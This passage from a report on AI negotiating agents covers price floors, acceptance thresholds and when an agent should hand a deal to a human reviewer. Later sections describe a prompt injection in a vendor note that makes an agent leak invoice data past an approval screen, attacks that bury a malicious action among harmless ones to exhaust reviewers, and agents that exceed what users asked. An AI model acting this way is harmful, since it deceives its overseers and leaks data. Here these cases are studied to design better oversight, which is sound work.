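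*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin, 2015) used actual transactions to estimate that local sales staff at a car-loan company raised profits by about 11% by adjusting the prices set at headquarters. It also calculated that central pricing based on the company's data could have raised profits by up to a further 20%. Phillips told Columbia Business School that negotiators add a lot when list prices are set poorly and much less when they are set well.

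Gangadhar compared two Indian vehicle dealerships over five years and 15,746 sales. From the third year, one dealership let its salespeople grant discounts without a manager's approval. Relative to the other dealership, it then sold about 36 more vehicles a month and earned about 372,000 rupees more in monthly gross profit. The salespeople paid for the discounts out of their own commissions on extras such as accessories and insurance. The dealership introduced those commissions at the same time, so the gains could have come from the commissions, the freedom to discount, or both. Local conditions could also have contributed, since there was only one dealership in each group.

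### How far this carries over to software

The case for discretion depends on the agent knowing something the principal doesn't. A human salesperson may have visited the customer's factory and learned things that never reached head office. A software agent's knowledge comes mostly from the conversation and from data the seller supplied, and the seller's pricing program can read both. This is close to the case in Lal's model where delegation has no advantage, and it supports designs like Cognizant's, which leave the price to conventional code.

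An experiment at an aluminum retailer suggests that consistent pricing can matter more than a salesperson's private knowledge. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) modeled each salesperson's past pricing and showed that person the model's recommended price in real time. The models lacked what the salesperson knew about the customer that day, but they applied the person's usual policy more consistently, and profits rose. According to the Columbia Business School summary, automation suited common orders from repeat customers, while complex orders and new customers benefited from human involvement. A firm could therefore give its agent a lower floor for repeat orders than for orders from new customers.

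Joseph's argument about effort mostly doesn't apply to an agent that answers messages about a listing, because the agent doesn't choose which customers to look for or get tired of haggling. But the agent can still be biased toward discounts, even without a commission. If the seller selects or adjusts it according to how many chats end in a sale, that rewards low prices much as a revenue commission does.

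A manager can raise a salesperson's limit after a few good years because the person is unlikely to change suddenly. But a software supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may have a different bias. If that happens, the firm should repeat its review of sample negotiations before relying on the old cap.

A seller could adapt the dealership's funding rule for software, which has no commission to lose, by giving the agent a monthly pool of discount money and letting it add to the pool by selling profitable extras. A pool of $2,000 would pay for twenty discounts of $100. The pool would act as a cumulative cap, so the agent would have to save its discounts for the sales that most need them, provided it can plan that far ahead.

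### A floor on the whole deal

Like the two-year replacement clause, payment terms, credits and returns can take a deal below the floor without changing the price. A buyer might offer $870 for the laptop if the seller will wait 90 days for payment, add a $50 credit toward the next purchase and accept a return for any reason. At a 10% annual cost of capital, the delay costs about $21. If the buyer has an 80% chance of using the credit, and would have bought the next item anyway, it costs $40 on average. If there is a 10% chance of a return, and each return costs $120 in shipping, inspection and lost resale value, that costs another $12:

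870 − 21 − 40 − 12 = $797

The deal's price is $70 above the floor, but its value after the expected cost of concessions is $3 below it. The $800 floor should therefore apply to the price minus the expected cost of every concession, including any the agent grants after the sale. For example, a sale at $850 followed by a $60 refund brings in $790. Refunds did take the place of discounts in a shop that Anthropic had its model run, as a later section describes.

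The buyer's ceiling should likewise cover finance charges and shipping as well as the price. Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, found that many car buyers respond much less to finance charges than to the vehicle's price, which gives dealers a reason to move costs into the loan. A buyer's agent that checks only the price has the same weakness.

Setting a total also lets the agent choose between concessions based on what it learns about the customer, who may care most about delivery or about payment dates. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2022) studied an agent that makes two decisions and is biased upward on both. If the bias is at least half the range, the principal can't usefully give the agent discretion over each decision separately, but can fix their sum and let the agent choose the split. For the laptop, the seller might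 tell the agent to concede exactly $100, divided as it likes between the price and free services. Because the agent can't give away more overall, it has no reason to ignore what it knows about the customer.

When the bias is smaller, such as a quarter of the range in the discount example, Kleiner found that the best rule is more complicated than a cap on the sum, because the rate at which the agent may trade one concession for the other should vary. Few sellers could estimate such a rule, but a floor on the total still prevents sales worth less than $800, even if it leaves problems unsolved above that amount.

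The total is accurate only if each term is priced correctly. If the seller assumes that customers use half their credits when they really use 80%, the calculation counts the $50 credit as $25, values the $797 deal at $812, and lets it pass. An agent looking for acceptable deals will tend to find the underpriced term, and so will counterparties who make repeated offers. Separate limits on credits and payment periods would contain the losses from such mistakes. If the seller can't price a term at all, such as a promise to buy only from one supplier, the total means little, and the agent should have no authority to agree to that term on its own.

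## When should the agent accept an offer without asking?

The $800 floor is what the laptop is worth to its seller if the bargaining ends without a sale. While offers are still coming in, the seller's position is worth more than that, because the next offer might be $900. An agent that accepts $810 on the first morning gains $10 over the floor but gives up the chance of a higher offer. The same $810 is worth taking on the last evening if no other buyer is likely to appear.

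An auto-accept rule therefore needs a threshold of its own, usually above the floor, and the threshold may have to change as time runs out. A buyer's agent has the same problem in reverse: the price it will accept should start low and rise toward the ceiling. (A later section describes language-model agents that settle too early when they have a large budget.)

### Rules from automated negotiation

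Researchers studied this decision long before language models could negotiate. In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (2013), Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker sorted existing programs' acceptance rules into a few types.

The simplest rule for a seller's agent is to accept any offer above a fixed amount, such as $870. Another is to compare the offer with the agent's own next proposal. Suppose the agent asked for $900 this morning and plans to ask for $880 tomorrow, and the buyer offers $885. The agent should accept, because its next proposal would ask for less than the buyer has just offered. Some programs compared the offer with their previous proposal instead, so they would refuse $885 because it is below $900. A cruder rule is to accept the current offer, whatever it is, once a set time has passed.

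Baarslag and colleagues proposed combining two rules. The agent accepts any offer that at least matches its own next proposal. Near the deadline, it also accepts an offer as good as the best one from a recent period equal in length to the time remaining. With one day left, the agent looks at the past day's offers, on the theory that the last day will probably bring similar ones.

The evidence comes from programs built for the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The top three programs all considered both the time and the value of the offer when deciding whether to accept. Another program did too, but finished last because of a mistake in its acceptance rule. Baarslag and colleagues then kept the bidding tactics of three leading entrants but replaced their acceptance rules, trying 102 alternatives. They tested each one in 2,520 three-minute negotiations over matters such as a supply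 contract for bicycle parts. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a negotiation that ended without a deal scored 0.

| Acceptance rule | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer worth at least 0.2 | 100% | 0.492 |
| Any offer worth at least 0.55 (the best constant) | 92% | 0.619 |
| Any offer worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.343 |
| Any offer once 95% of the time has passed | 100% | 0.648 |
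| Any offer that matches the agent's next proposal | 81% | 0.683 |
| The same, but allowing a small shortfall | 89% | 0.737 |
| The programs' original rules | 89% | 0.737 |
| The combination, with the late phase starting at 98% | 100% | 0.762 |

The average score is the share of negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by the average score of those deals. With the 0.9 constant, the deals averaged 0.952, but so few negotiations ended in a deal that the overall average was only 0.343. The best constant was about 0.6 for the bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for two people choosing groceries together, so a shop that applies one percentage to its whole catalog will set it wrong for many products.

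These tests favored rules that wait and then settle. Delay carried no penalty, an agent got nothing if talks broke down, and the opponents could not accept offers, so the agent had to close every deal itself. But the laptop's seller still has something worth $800 if talks break down. An agent that takes any offer at the deadline might sell for $760, and the combined rule could do the same if recent offers had all been poor. Whichever rule the seller chooses, the agent also has to check that the offer meets the seller's floor.

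### The best threshold for the laptop

A seller who can forecast the offers can calculate exactly when to accept. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, treat acceptance as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone sees offers one at a time and has to decide when to stop looking. They solve it by starting with the last offer and working backward.

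Suppose each offer for the laptop is equally likely to be anything from $760 to $960, regardless of earlier offers. Waiting for each further offer costs $10, a refused offer can't be accepted later, and ending with no deal is worth $800.

At the last offer there is nothing left to wait for, so the agent should accept $800 or more.

With one further offer to come, the agent has to compare the offer in hand with the value of waiting. There is a 20% chance that the last offer will be below $800, and then the seller keeps the laptop, which is worth $800. There is an 80% chance that it will be higher, and offers between $800 and $960 average $880. Waiting is therefore worth

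0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 880 − 10 = $854

and the agent should accept $854 or more.

With two further offers to come, the agent that refuses will next use the $854 threshold. There is a 47% chance that the next offer falls short, which leaves the agent in a position worth $854, and a 53% chance that it doesn't, in which case it averages $907:

0.47 × 854 + 0.53 × 907 − 10 = $872

The same step works for any number of offers. If *v* is the threshold for the next offer, the threshold for the current one is

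*v* + (960 − *v*)²/400 − 10

The middle term is the chance that the next offer beats *v*, (960 − *v*)/200, multiplied by the average amount by which it does so, (960 − *v*)/2. The threshold is $881 with three further offers and $887 with four. It never rises above about $897, because at that price the expected improvement from another offer equals the $10 cost of waiting. A seller with a steady stream of buyers and no deadline can therefore use $897 throughout.

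Starting from the first of three offers, the declining threshold is worth $891 on average, after counting waiting costs and the times the laptop doesn't sell, while accepting the first offer above the floor is worth $877. A constant threshold of $855 is worth $889, so in this example $12 of the $14 gain comes from setting the threshold above the floor and only $2 from lowering it over time. However, the constant threshold leaves the laptop unsold about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the declining one.

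### Changing the assumptions

The acceptance thresholds fall when waiting is less attractive. If waiting costs $20 per further offer, they are $858 with two offers to come and $844 with one. A shortage of buyers lowers them more. If there is only a 50% chance that one more buyer will write, the $854 threshold drops to $822.

The thresholds also fall if offers cluster in the middle of the range, because very high offers become rare. With a triangular distribution over the same range, centered on $860, the thresholds are $863 and $851. Baarslag and Hindriks found a similar effect in a simulated negotiation over tobacco control. With 100 offers to come, the agent should hold out for 0.93 of the maximum, compared with 0.98 when all values are equally likely.

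If refused offers stay open, the agent can be choosier, because waiting risks only the $10. It should hold out for $897 as long as any further offer is to come, then take the best offer it has if that is at least $800. Real buyers fall between keeping every refused offer open and withdrawing every one. If a refused offer has a 50% chance of still being available, the threshold with one further offer to come is $866. *Optimal Stopping Problem with Uncertain Recall* (Ikuta, 1988) analyzes a general version in which the chance of losing an offer depends on how long ago it arrived.

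An agent can sometimes keep an offer open by delaying its answer, an option it loses if it replies to every message within seconds. On its UK site, eBay gives sellers 24 hours to respond, so an agent with an $860 offer could wait most of the day to see whether anyone offers more.

The method has a more serious problem when the seller doesn't know what offers to expect. Suppose the market is either weak, with offers between $760 and $860, or strong, with offers between $860 and $960, and one further offer is to come. An offer of $850 shows that the market is weak, which makes waiting worth $808, so the agent should accept. An offer of $870 shows that the market is strong, which makes waiting worth $900, so the agent should refuse. With a single threshold, the agent can't accept $850 and refuse $870. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines when the usual rules still hold for a seller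 who learns about the market from the offers themselves.

Baarslag and Hindriks also call the lack of a forecast of the opponent's bids a serious impediment to using their method. Against opponents that made random offers, their rule outscored every program from the 2010 and 2011 competitions, but this was the most favorable test because the rule had the correct distribution of offers. They then combined the rule with a method for predicting an unknown opponent's bids, and report that it still did better than existing acceptance rules.

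The assumption that offers are random is more plausible when a deal has many terms than when price is the only issue. In the 2011 competition, only 25% of moves gave the other side a better deal than the previous bid, partly because the programs didn't know what their opponents wanted. When only price is at issue, a buyer knows that the seller wants more money, and one buyer's offers usually rise, so the agent should expect the next offer to be higher than the last if the buyer stays.

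The calculation also leaves out counteroffers. An offer above the threshold is better than waiting for another buyer, but the current buyer may be willing to pay more. Suppose the agent selling the laptop has an offer of $880 with two more offers to come, and accepting is worth $8 more than waiting. Asking for $900 instead would gain $20 if the buyer agrees and lose $8 if the buyer leaves, so the counteroffer is worthwhile if the buyer is at least 30% likely to agree.

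### What eBay's records show

The laptop's seller set eBay's Best Offer to automatically accept offers of at least $870, refuse those below $800, and message the seller about any in between. eBay requires the acceptance limit to be below the listed price. After a refusal, a buyer can try again, up to a total of three offers per item in most categories.

The $870 limit is close to the right threshold when two more offers are still to come, but it is too high for the last offer. The messages make up for this, because a seller who has heard from no one else can accept $830 manually.

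*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 25 million exchanges of offers from roughly a year of listings on eBay's US site. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, declined 40% and countered 27%, and 45% of the exchanges led to a deal. Buyers opened at an average of 61% of the listed price, which would be $610 for the laptop, so a real seller might see many offers below the $760 to $960 range assumed above. A refusal often wasn't final, since 37% of buyers whose first offer was declined made another.

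Sellers were more likely to accept the first offer when the item was cheap. Backus and colleagues take this as a sign that each round of haggling has a fixed cost, and the threshold formula gives the same result. Suppose every figure for a $100 item is a tenth of the laptop's, except that waiting still costs $10. Waiting for one more offer would be worth $76.40, less than the $80 from no deal, so the agent should take the first offer above the floor. Software lowers the cost of haggling, which gives agents a reason to hold out longer than people do on cheap items.

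People were also more likely to accept an offer halfway between the two sides' positions than some offers that would have left them with more money. This is useful to an agent choosing a counteroffer to a human buyer, but it makes a poor rule for accepting offers. If the laptop's agent accepted any midpoint, a buyer who opened at $500 could then offer $750, halfway to the $1,000 asking price, and get the laptop for less than its floor price.

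Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products, mostly used electronics, to estimate how many worthwhile deals fail. They inferred ranges for reservation prices from what people offered, accepted and refused. When the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, at least 37% of negotiations for the median product still ended without a deal. The figure depends on assumptions about how offers relate to values. Stronger assumptions implied more failures but conflicted with the data.

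The automatic limits provided a check on these estimates. A seller who will accept $870 automatically must value the item at $870 or less, and one who automatically declines anything below $800 must value it at $800 or more. Freyberger and Larsen note that if a buyer could make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the seller would do best to set both limits at the reservation price, which matches the $800 threshold for the last offer. The gap between a seller's two limits leaves room for further bargaining.

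Sellers who used the automatic limits seemed to miss fewer deals. For the eight products with enough data, at least 30% of worthwhile deals failed with the limits and at least 36% without them. These are minimums, so the true failure rate could be higher with the limits than without them. Sellers who turn on automatic acceptance may also already be more eager to sell.

Freyberger and Larsen suggest that the effect, if it is real, comes from commitment. A seller who reads an $880 offer may ask for $900 and lose the buyer, whereas automatic acceptance closes the deal before the seller can make a counteroffer. That would increase the number of sales but not necessarily the seller's profit, because a counteroffer can be a good gamble even though it sometimes loses the sale. A lower limit set too high could also cancel the benefit by turning away offers that the seller would have taken.

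Price limits don't cover the messages buyers write, which can also affect whether a negotiation succeeds. In 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that this reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who wrote messages because of the change. The effect took time to appear, and the messages suggest that regular users were learning what to write.

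### Conditions other than price

An offer may pass the price test but leave out other terms the agent needs before accepting. For example, "I'll take it for $880" leaves out who pays for shipping, when the money will arrive and whether the buyer can return the laptop. The seller should list the terms that every offer must contain and let the agent accept only when all of them have permitted values. When a term is missing, the agent can usually ask the buyer without interrupting the seller.

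The buyer's identity affects what the offer is worth. If there is a 10% chance that a stranger will reverse the payment after receiving the laptop, and the seller would then recover nothing, an $880 offer is worth $792. An $850 offer from a customer with a long record of paying is better. The seller could require a higher price from unknown accounts, but waiting for payment that the buyer can't easily reverse is safer. eBay's UK site usually requires immediate payment when a seller accepts a Best Offer, though sellers can turn this off. Immediate payment protects against buyers who never pay, but not against every later dispute.

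The agent should next check that the item is still available. An earlier section described language models that promised one item to two buyers. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the laptop and accept the offer in a single step, so that no other acceptance can happen in between. The agent also has to account for its own outstanding counteroffers, because a buyer could accept one at any moment. On eBay, a seller can send counteroffers to several buyers at once, and the first to accept gets the item. An agent bargaining by email has no platform to enforce such a rule, so before accepting a buyer's offer, it should withdraw its outstanding counteroffers or make them subject to availability.

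Offers also expire. Suppose a buyer's $880 offer expires at noon and the agent accepts it at 12:05, after turning away another buyer at $875. The first buyer may no longer be willing to pay, and the second has gone. The agent should check the expiry time immediately before accepting. It should also recheck the threshold then, because other buyers may have written or left in the meantime.

Finally, the text the agent accepts has to match the text the buyer offered. Suppose a buyer offers $880 plus shipping, then revises the offer to $880 with free shipping, and the agent replies "deal." The two sides could disagree about which version they agreed to. *A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (2024) avoids this by letting agents send only offers, acceptances and rejections, and by tying each acceptance to one offer in one negotiation. An agent can accept at most one offer in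 each negotiation, and the negotiation expires if nobody acts. However, the agent could still sell one laptop to two buyers, because each buyer is in a separate negotiation.

If someone can edit an offer without changing its number, the agent could accept terms it hasn't checked. Software can detect such edits with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the offer's full text and changes if even one character does. The system calculates the hash when it checks the offer and again just before it sends the acceptance, and it stops if the two differ.

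The checks also have to cover the full offer, not the agent's summary. A language model might summarize a two-page offer as "$880, buyer pays shipping" and leave out a clause promising free replacement for two years. The summary would pass every check, but the seller would still owe the replacement. If the full text contains a clause that matches none of the permitted terms, the agent should not accept without asking, however high the price.

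## When should the agent hand the deal to a human?

The offer at the end of the previous section needed human review because it contained a clause nobody had priced. Asking about every offer would take up people's time and keep counterparties waiting, so it makes sense for the agent to ask only when a reviewer is likely to prevent a bigger loss.

### A rule for asking

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent is about to accept a deal. There is a chance *p* that the deal is wrong, meaning the firm would refuse it after a proper look, and a wrong deal costs *L*. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.

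If the agent asks first, the firm pays *c* for the reviewer's time and *d* for the delay. The reviewer catches a wrong deal with probability *q*, so some wrong deals still get through, and the expected cost is

*c* + *d* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*)

This is less than *p* × *L* when

*p* × *L* × *q* > *c* + *d*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is the price of asking.

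Suppose a wrong deal loses 30% of its value, a review costs $12 (18 minutes at the $40 an hour assumed earlier) and the delay costs 0.1% of the deal's value. The agent should then ask about any deal worth more than

12 ÷ (0.3 × *p* × *q* − 0.001)

| Chance the deal is wrong | Chance the reviewer catches it | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | $3,750 |
| 2% | 40% | about $8,570 |
| 10% | 70% | $600 |

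An inattentive reviewer more than doubles the deal size above which the agent should ask a human. If the reviewer misses too many wrong deals, asking costs more than it saves at any size, because the cost of delay grows with the deal. This happens, for example, when 2% of deals are wrong and the reviewer catches fewer than about 17% of the wrong ones.

The rule leaves out the cost of good deals that reviewers refuse. For a $10,000 deal with a 2% chance of being wrong, asking a reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes prevents $42 of losses on average and costs $22, a gain of $20. If a good deal is worth $500 to the firm, a reviewer who wrongly refuses more than about 4% of good deals wipes out that gain. The loss is smaller if the counterparty will make another offer.

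### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Chow published a similar rule in 1970 for programs that sort items into categories and may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries some fraction of that. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the program should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The difference between 88% and 96% confidence doesn't matter, because the program answers in both cases. Similarly, a firm doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, as long as it knows which side of the threshold a deal is on.

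When the reviewer is perfect (*q* = 1), the handoff formula reduces to Chow's rule, and the agent should ask when *p* exceeds (*c* + *d*)/*L*, that is, when its confidence falls below 1 − (*c* + *d*)/*L*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary from case to case, which suits deals where a delay costs more as the sum grows.

Human reviewers make mistakes, and research on "learning to defer" takes those mistakes into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with introducing the problem by including the human expert's decisions in the loss function. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a program and its handoff rule on samples of an expert's decisions, so the program adapts to that expert's strengths and weaknesses.

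A firm may also have several people the agent can ask. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a fee and defines the best choice as the one with the lowest total of fee and expected loss. Suppose a mistake on a $10,000 deal loses the firm $3,000. An assistant costs $22, including the cost of delay, and catches 40% of mistakes, while a lawyer costs $100 and catches 90%.

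| Who decides | Total cost if 2% of deals are wrong | Total cost if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | $60 | $300 |
| The agent, checked by the assistant | $58 | $202 |
| The agent, checked by the lawyer | $106 | $130 |

The assistant is barely worth asking about a routine deal, and a risky one should go straight to the lawyer.

The decision to involve a human also depends on whether they will check the deal or take it over. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies an AI model that can hand a task to a stronger model to complete. Just before finishing, the first model should hand over if its chance of success is below the stronger model's chance minus the ratio of the handover cost to the loss from an error. By that rule, an agent that gets 90% of deals right should never hand over to a person who gets 70% right. But a person who can only block deals, and blocks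 70% of the wrong ones, is worth asking about any deal above $600. A manager therefore has to be better at negotiating than the agent only if they take over the deal.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a user to confirm an action or return control so that the user can change its details before it happens.

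Shaikh also shows that continuing for a while can be better than handing over immediately, because doing so may reveal whether the model is on track. A negotiating agent can often find this out by asking the counterparty just one more question.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The simplest way to get *p* is to ask the agent how sure it is, but this works badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human. The models' choices implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%.

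The models also had different confidence thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its accuracy was about 53%, compared with 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same company. A firm that swaps one model for another could therefore change how often its agent asks, even if the instructions stay the same.

Telling a model how much worse a mistake is than asking a human helps only somewhat. If a mistake is four times as bad, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 75%. Giving one small model this ratio raised its share of correct choices from 62% to 64%, and also letting it reason at length raised the share to 79%. Training on worked calculations raised the share to almost 100%, but the researchers had given the model its accuracy for each case. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and the share fell to about 84%.

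None of these tasks was a negotiation, and newer models may judge themselves more accurately. Still, the firm is safer estimating *p* from its own records and using ordinary code for the comparison.

### Triggers other than price

A single dollar threshold is crude because *p*, *L* and *q* all vary between deals. A firm that requires human review only above $3,750 would let its agent place a $2,000 order with an unknown supplier unreviewed. If such orders go wrong 10% of the time, a review would cost $14 and prevent $42 of losses on average.

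A new supplier should therefore trigger a handoff at a much lower price, at least until it has delivered a few times. Unusual terms should too, and they can raise *L* as well as *p*. For instance, a promise to buy from only one supplier could cost far more than the order itself.

*L* also depends on whether the firm can undo the deal. If free returns cut the loss on a wrong purchase from 30% of its value to 3%, the $600 threshold in the table rises to about $10,900. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for outliers, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users choose an amount above which the agent must ask.

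Other outliers involve no unusual price or term. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A buyer's agent with a $900 ceiling might find the laptop for $820 and, still within the ceiling, add a $60 case the buyer didn't ask for.

When facts are missing, the agent should first ask the counterparty and hand off only if it can't get an answer. When talks stall, the usual risk is that the agent will walk away from a good deal, so *p* becomes the chance that walking away is a mistake and *L* becomes the gain the firm would miss.

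A system outside the agent needs to trigger the handoff when it detects possible manipulation. A counterparty who has talked the agent into a bad deal may also have convinced it that nothing is wrong, so the agent's own estimate of the risk is unreliable. Separate code can look for warning signs such as new bank details, requests for confidential information, or text that addresses the AI directly.

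### GAIA, step by step

Zhao and Li's GAIA combines triggers like these into a full procedure. In their main example, a company wants to hire a senior developer, and the hiring manager lets the agent discuss salaries from $80,000 to $100,000.

The agent opens with the one multiple-choice question whose answer should reveal the most. It asks what most constrains the candidate, who replies that they need visa sponsorship. In the screening stage that follows, the agent asks about time zones, skills, start date and expected pay but makes no offers.

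The agent may start negotiating once it knows 8 of 11 required facts, enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. A fact counts only if the software that extracts it from the conversation gives it a high enough confidence score, typically 70% to 90% depending on the risk. In the basic version, every fact has equal weight, so an unknown interview time counts as much as an unfinished background check. Zhao and Li offer an optional weighted version, which seems better for any purchase where one missing certificate could prevent the deal.

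In the negotiation stage, the agent's first draft says the company is exploring $90,000 to $100,000, subject to approval. The draft passes the language check and stays within the range, so the system sends it. A draft that agreed to pay a supplier in 30 days, when company policy is 60 days, would go to the principal instead.

The candidate asks for $105,000. This is $5,000 over the limit, and the agent may neither accept nor refuse. It pauses and writes to the manager. The message has to contain:

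- the current stage and the last few messages;
- the facts the agent has learned and those still missing;
- the limit at risk, and any binding language the system has detected;
- the options, with their drawbacks;
- a direct request for a decision.

The manager can counter at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, seek executive approval for $105,000, or keep searching, which would delay the hire by two to four weeks. After the manager chooses, the agent goes back to the candidate.

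The formula shows why a handoff is better than an automatic refusal here. If there is a 20% chance that the company would pay $105,000, and hiring this candidate is worth $10,000 more than continuing the search, asking the manager is worth about $2,000, which easily covers a few minutes of the manager's time.

The agent could have asked sooner, though. The candidate had said during screening that they expected $90,000 to $110,000, which showed before the first offer that the salary might exceed the approved range. The agent's first offer was also at the top of the approved range, which left no room to raise it.

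A negotiation can end in agreement after the agent summarizes the terms, or it can end with no deal, a handoff or a timeout. Besides the triggers described earlier, a hostile tone can cause a handoff. If the software that evaluates the counterparty's messages is less than 70% confident, the agent asks a clarifying question before involving the manager.

GAIA is a specification, and Zhao and Li have not run the tests they propose for it, such as comparing gates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so these numbers are starting points. The promise that no unauthorized commitment goes out also depends on software recognizing every binding phrase, and Zhao and Li note that such software can miss paraphrases.

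### How many mistakes do reviewers catch?

A well-written message helps only if someone reads it, so the value of *q* matters a lot. The best direct evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

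A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if only 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 98%. To measure *q*, someone has to plant requests known to be bad and count how many the reviewers catch.

In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

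These figures would make most of the handoffs in the table pointless. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 17%, the agent should ask only about deals above $600,000. If *q* drops to 13.6% and *p* stays the same, it should never ask. If *q* is 5%, asking makes sense only when more than 6.7% of deals are wrong, and even then only for very large ones.

Purchasing staff would probably do better than this. The testers had no code of their own at stake, while a manager who has to answer for a $50,000 order has more reason to read it. A price is also easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that reduces the number of requests. But a firm that assumes 70% without testing its reviewers is probably overestimating them.

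Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes automation bias, in which people trust automated output so much that they stop forming their own view of the task. Users of an agent have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Some give up on supervising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. (A later section describes an AI supervisor that approved most requests, and people who didn't notice that their agents had got them worse deals.)

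### When asking more catches less

If reviewers tire, each review makes them a little worse at judging the next deal. Suppose a firm closes 100 deals a day. Twenty are risky, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the other 80 are routine, each with a 1% chance. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees only the risky deals catches 70% of the mistakes in them, but one who sees all 100 deals catches 40%. Reviewing only the risky deals then catches an average of 1.4 wrong deals a day, while reviewing everything catches 1.12 and costs another $960 in reviewers' time.

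Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it received only the riskiest 64% of actions. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the best share of actions to send to a real reviewer might be very different.

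Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to account for a person's accumulated workload when deciding what to hand over. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, though the people in these tests were also simulated. Zhang and colleagues cite a real case in which a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical.

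An opponent can exploit a human reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only about a quarter of them, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions. A supplier could try something similar by making dozens of small out-of-range requests before the one that matters. A cap on handoffs from any one counterparty would limit this, and reaching the cap is a reason for a person to look at the whole conversation.

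### What the reviewer sees

Better messages can raise *q* without adding requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. When the agent asks for permission to send the report, the request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name.

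Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, some of them in procurement. The volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests when they saw a short description of the action. They approved 24% with the most elaborate screen, which showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and its consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from providing more information. The difference between the log and the elaborate screen could be chance.

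Raising *q* from 45% to 76% in this way lowers the handoff threshold for routine deals from about $7,060 to $3,380. But refusals of good requests also rose, from 8% to 14%. On the earlier $10,000 deal, refusals at that rate would cost about $69 if they were final, more than the $45 of losses the review prevents. Half the requests in the study were bad, which may have made people more suspicious than a purchasing manager would be. Even so, reviewers should be able to query a deal or ask for a changed term without rejecting it.

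For a negotiation, the message should quote the clause that caused the handoff and show it next to the principal's limit. It should also list the concessions the agent has made, since a reviewer will judge an $870 price differently if they know about the free shipping. These facts should come from the system's records, not from the agent's own summary.

IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short, including the risk or a confidence score, and asking for a written reason before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer. Approving a two-page contract in four seconds, for example, suggests that the reviewer didn't read it.

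### Batches, samples and automatic checks

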